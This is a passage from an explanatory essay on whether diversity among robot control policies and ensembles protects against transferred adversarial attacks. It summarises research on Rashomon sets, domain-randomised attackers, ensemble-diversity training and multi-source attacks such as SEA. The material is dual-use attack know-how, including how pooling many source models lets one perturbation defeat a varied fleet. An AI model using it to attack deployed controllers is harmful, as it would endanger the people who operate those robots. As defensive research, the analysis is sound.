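C has the longest weights of the four policies, but the attack fails on it because of the angle between its weights and A's. D's weights point in a direction much closer to A's, but they are short, so no attack of this length moves D's sum very far. Varied training could protect a pool of policies by shortening the weights, widening the angles between them, or both. It could also shorten the weights while narrowing the angles, which is what should happen if the monoculture argument is right.

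Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a paper first released in 2025, proved a related theorem about *Rashomon sets*, which are sets of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. They consider linear classifiers, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1 and a loss $\phi$ that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confidently right. If an attacker builds an attack of length $\eta$ on the best model $\hat{w}$, the average loss of another model $w$ on the $n$ attacked inputs is

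$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\big(y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \eta\,\|w\|\cos(w, \hat{w})\big).$$

The term after the minus sign is the shift derived above. With the exponential loss $\phi(m) = \exp(-m)$, the attack multiplies a model's loss by $\exp(\eta\|w\|\cos(w,\hat{w}))$. For weights of length 1 and $\eta = 1$, the loss is multiplied by 2.46 at a cosine of 0.9 and does not change at a cosine of 0.

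They also derived a limit that holds for any classifier. On the attacked inputs, a second model's error rate is at least the attacked model's error rate minus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If an attack makes the first model wrong on 90% of inputs and the second gives the same answer on 95% of them, the second must be wrong on at least 85%.

Disagreement is therefore necessary for protection but not sufficient. For example, two linear classifiers with the same weights and different thresholds disagree on some inputs, but an attack that shifts one classifier's weighted sum shifts the other's by the same amount.

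In experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues attacked the most accurate tree and tested the others on the same altered inputs. The trees whose ordinary predictions differed most from the best tree's tended to withstand the attack best. The researchers suggest keeping a varied set of good models and switching to another after discovering an attack. However, releasing many different models makes it easier to reconstruct their training data, though this should matter less for a policy trained on simulated data.

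All of this requires different policies that all perform well. Widening the training range may leave fewer of them, because a policy must then do well in the added environments as well as the original ones. The remaining policies could still be quite different from one another.

### Differences that attacks can cross

Real policies can differ in many ways at once, and some of these differences are easier for an attack to cross. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, investigated this by randomising the attacker's training instead of the victim's. Their attacker is a network that alters the readings of two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They trained it against many policies and tested it on policies it had not met. These are the features they varied:

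| Feature | Number of variants | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 21 | The masses of the body parts |
| Reward function | 5 | The task, such as the walker's target speed |
| Action space | 5 | The number of outputs, with extra ones ignored and missing ones set to zero |
| Learning algorithm | 4 | The method that trained the policy |
| Network structure | 4 (the supplement lists 3) | The number of layers |

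In most of the tests, one feature was varied, and the attacker was trained on some of its variants and then used against a policy trained with another. When the dynamics, network structure or action space varied, the randomised attacker generally did more damage than an attacker trained without randomisation, and it sometimes outdid attacks with full access to the target. Attacks transferred least well when the reward changed, and there the randomised attacker was sometimes worse than the one trained without randomisation.

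Attacks transferred inconsistently between learning algorithms. In one test on the half-cheetah, an attacker trained on another algorithm's policy did more harm to the target policy than an attacker trained on a policy from the target's own algorithm. Varying all the features together didn't always improve the attack, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the unstable transfer between rewards and between algorithms.

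Domain randomisation and ADR mostly vary the dynamics, so they seem mainly to introduce differences that attacks of this kind transfer across easily. This is an inference from Pan and colleagues' results, and they did not test it. Each of their victims trained with one fixed set of masses, and a policy trained with all 21 sets might have been harder to attack. They also varied only masses, which are a small part of what ADR can vary.

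The result applies more directly to a pool in which each policy trains on its own subset of conditions. If the same attack works on a robot with heavy legs and a robot with light legs, training each policy on its own range of friction may not make the policies different enough to stop it.

Manufacturers can't easily use differences in reward as a defence. Pan and colleagues suggest keeping the reward function secret, but their reward functions were for different behaviour, with target speeds for the walker ranging from 0 to 10. A company whose robots all do the same job could vary only the smaller terms in the reward, such as penalties for using energy or dragging the feet, to give the robots different gaits. It isn't known whether that would stop an attack.

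### Transfer that works in one direction

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* measured how well attacks transferred between publicly available policies for three simulated robots, with policies from several training algorithms for each robot. The attacks moved the robot into a slightly different physical position from which it later failed, without falsifying its readings.

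The clearest asymmetry was on the one-legged hopper. The two hopper policies mentioned earlier were trained with algorithms called PPO and A2C. The A2C policy failed from 98% of the states that were dangerous for the PPO policy, while the PPO policy failed from only 13% of the states that were dangerous for the A2C policy. The A2C policy also failed from 97% of the dangerous states found for a policy trained with a third algorithm, TRPO, compared with 23% for the PPO policy.

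The angle between two policies can't explain this, since it is the same in both directions. Another possible explanation is that A2C's policy is less stable, so that nearly everything that topples PPO's policy also topples it, but the test results only partly support this. If the two sets of dangerous states came from the same collection of possible states, A2C's set would have to be about 7.5 times as large as PPO's. In tests with random changes of position, A2C's policy did fail about three times as often (1.29% of trials compared with 0.41%). But when the attack searched for dangerous states, it succeeded more often against PPO's policy (5.27% of trials) than against A2C's (2.18%). The weaknesses of PPO's policy therefore seem to be rarer but easier to find by searching, so it isn't simply the more stable of the two.

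A varied pool offers no protection in physical states from which no policy can recover. A robot that is already toppling forward, for example, may fall whatever it does next. But this wasn't the usual reason for A2C's failures, because PPO's policy recovered from 87% of the same states.

The other robots showed different patterns. On a four-legged robot, more than 78% of the dangerous states found for the policy trained with DDPG were also dangerous for each of the other policies. On the half-cheetah, attacks transferred less overall, and those built on the policy trained with SAC seldom worked on any other. Each robot had only one policy per algorithm, so the algorithm may matter less than the luck of a particular training run. A developer therefore can't conclude from these figures that mixing, for example, A2C with PPO will protect a pool. On the hopper, an attacker who knew only PPO's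 policy could have attacked A2C's as well, much as we would expect from Schneier's objection about weak components.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

Developers could deliberately train policies to differ. Researchers have worked on this for *ensembles*, groups of models whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging. An attack that fools only one member often leaves the average correct, so an ensemble benefits if its members have different weaknesses. A policy pool also needs members with different weaknesses, although each robot runs only one of the policies.

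Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, penalise overlap in the non-robust features that members of an ensemble use. One round of their training works roughly like this:

1. Take two training images, such as a dog and a cat.
2. Alter the cat image slightly, until one member's internal features for it resemble those for the dog.
3. Train the other members to label the altered image "cat".
4. Repeat with images altered to mislead each of the other members.

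The other members of the ensemble learn not to rely on the pattern that misled the first one. Each member can keep fragile features that the others don't share. This preserves accuracy better than adversarial training, which pushes every member away from fragile features. The DVERGE paper reports that its method nearly eliminates transfer within the ensemble without significantly reducing accuracy on normal images. The method needs about as much computation as adversarial training because both create new altered images at every step.

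*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a method called TRS, which pushes the members' gradients towards right angles and also makes the members smoother. For a linear model the gradient is the set of weights, so the penalty on gradient angles acts on the cosine in the formula above. Smoothness matters because a real network's gradients change from one input to the next. Two networks could have gradients at right angles for the original image but similar gradients a short distance away, where a multi-step attack will end up.

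But smoothness can also increase the share of successful attacks that transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, trained sets of three image classifiers with a cap on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. As they tightened the cap, each network became more robust individually, but the transfer rate, which counts only attacks that had already fooled their source, rose. These measurements on real networks show the problem described in the monoculture argument.

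They explain it with a bound. If no change within the attacker's limit $\epsilon$ can alter either model's loss by more than $L\epsilon$, where $L$ measures the models' sensitivity, the two losses on the same attacked input can differ by at most

$$2L\epsilon + \text{their difference before the attack}.$$

Lowering $L$ forces the two models to respond more similarly. The bound alone is weak evidence because it also holds when an attack fails against both models. The measured increase in transfer is stronger evidence.

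The cap can make both models safer against an attack of a given size even if it makes them more similar. Suppose it halves the length of two linear models' weights, from 1 to 0.5, and raises the cosine between them from 0.5 to 0.8. An attack of length $\eta$ then shifts the source by $0.5\eta$ instead of $\eta$, and the other model by $0.4\eta$ instead of $0.5\eta$. But an attacker who can make the attack large enough to break the source is now more likely to break the other model as well.

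No one seems to have measured whether domain randomisation makes policies less sensitive in this way. If it does, it might raise the transfer rate too.

The remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose is to keep the cap and add a penalty on similar layers. For each layer $f$ of one network and the corresponding layer $g$ of another, training finds the $k$ input directions that each amplifies most, $v_i$ for $f$ and $v'_i$ for $g$. It then adds to the loss

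$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big[\max\big(0, \|f(v'_i)\| - m\big) + \max\big(0, \|g(v_i)\| - m\big)\Big],$$

where the $w_i$ say how much each direction counts and $m$ is the amount of amplification that goes unpunished. Each layer therefore pays a price for amplifying the directions to which its counterpart is most sensitive.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of ensembles under transferred attacks by 6 percentage points, and adding it to earlier methods for diversifying ensembles raised accuracy by up to 10.7 points. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of networks, but each comparison takes little compute. In an ensemble of $N$ networks, each network's extra computation is similar to processing $N - 1$ more inputs per training step.

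Diversity helps less against an attacker who has the whole ensemble and can attack all its members together. Li and colleagues tested several methods this way, each combined with adversarial training. An ensemble trained with TRS classified 80.4% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly and 39.1% under their strongest suite of attacks. The figures for DVERGE were 85.4% and 44.3%.

The paper's proposed method reached 85.7% and 51.8%. It focuses each member's training on the images over which the others disagree, so that its vote can decide those cases correctly, rather than making the members differ more. This is useful when several models' outputs are combined, but it wouldn't help a robot that runs a single policy.

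These methods all come from image classification, and using them on policies would raise a practical problem because each model has to train with access to the others. A company could do that for its own fleet, but competing companies would have to share their policies with one another. The methods would be most useful for removing shared weaknesses that none of the companies has noticed.

### Attackers with many source models

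An attacker can respond to a varied pool by building the attack on many different sources. The linear case shows why this works. Suppose all the policies have weights of length 1, with the same cosine $c$ between every pair. The attacker adds up the weights of $n$ source policies, points the attack against the total, and keeps its length at $\eta$. Its effect on a policy outside the source set, as a share of what a tailored attack would achieve, is

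$$\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)c}} .$$

| Cosine between every pair | 1 source | 4 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building an attack on more source policies cancels out what is peculiar to each and leaves what they share. This helps the attack little when the policies are nearly identical, because one source is already enough. It helps most when the policies differ considerably but still have something in common, like policies A and C, whose cosine similarity is 0.30. A policy is safe from an attack built entirely on other policies only if it has nothing in common with them.

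Even policies whose attack directions have a cosine of 0 with each other can fail together if the attacker has all of them as sources. An attack built on four such policies has half as much effect on each as an attack of the same length tailored to that policy, so doubling its length breaks all four. For 100 policies, the attack would have to be ten times as long as a tailored one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, demonstrated the effect of extra sources with attacks on image classifiers. They had 20 pretrained source networks and eight targets, and each attack took ten steps, changing no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. Using all 20 networks at every step takes five times as much time and memory as using four. Their method, Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), instead draws a new random set of four at each step. These are the success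 rates for one widely used type of attack:

| Sources | Average over eight targets | ViT-base | Swin-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 72.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| Four drawn from 20 at each step (SEA) | 88.4% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| All 20 at every step | 93.2% | 85.5% | 87.4% |

ViT-base and Swin-base are transformers, while all 20 sources are convolutional networks. This difference in design blocked nearly half the attacks when the attacker had four fixed sources, but only about one in seven when the attacker had all 20. Varying the network design raised the number of attacks needed in the digit-classifier pools of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, but an attacker with enough sources may be able to overcome much of that advantage.

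The SEA experiments also cast doubt on angles as a measure of safety, because they suggest that two policies may share a weakness even when their gradients are at right angles. In one test with three source networks, the average cosine between their gradients was only about 0.006, so the linear formula would predict almost no transfer between them. Yet an attack built on those three fooled four defended targets 31% of the time. The researchers did not report the angles between sources and targets, but there is no obvious reason for those to have been much smaller. More likely, the gradients change as the attack moves away from the original image, and ten steps are enough to reach a direction that misleads many networks.

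None of the targets was trained to differ from the sources, so the results don't show how SEA would do against a pool trained with DVERGE or LOTOS. Hsu and colleagues are more optimistic about defence, arguing that attacking several diverse models at once takes a lot of computation and that there may be no single change that fools them all. In their experiments, switching to another decision tree could still help against attacks on several trees. But joint attacks are harder to construct against decision trees than against neural networks, because decision trees have no gradients to follow.

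The nearest equivalent to SEA for policies is the attacker that Pan and colleagues trained against many victims in 2020. Source policies are harder to collect than source image classifiers because fewer are available to download, but an attacker who knows the developers' training method and has a suitable simulator can train more. Each new random initialisation produces another source that resembles the targets. A developer who wants lasting differences from the attacker's sources has to vary something the attacker can't easily reproduce, and the published ranges of a standard randomisation scheme are easy to reproduce.
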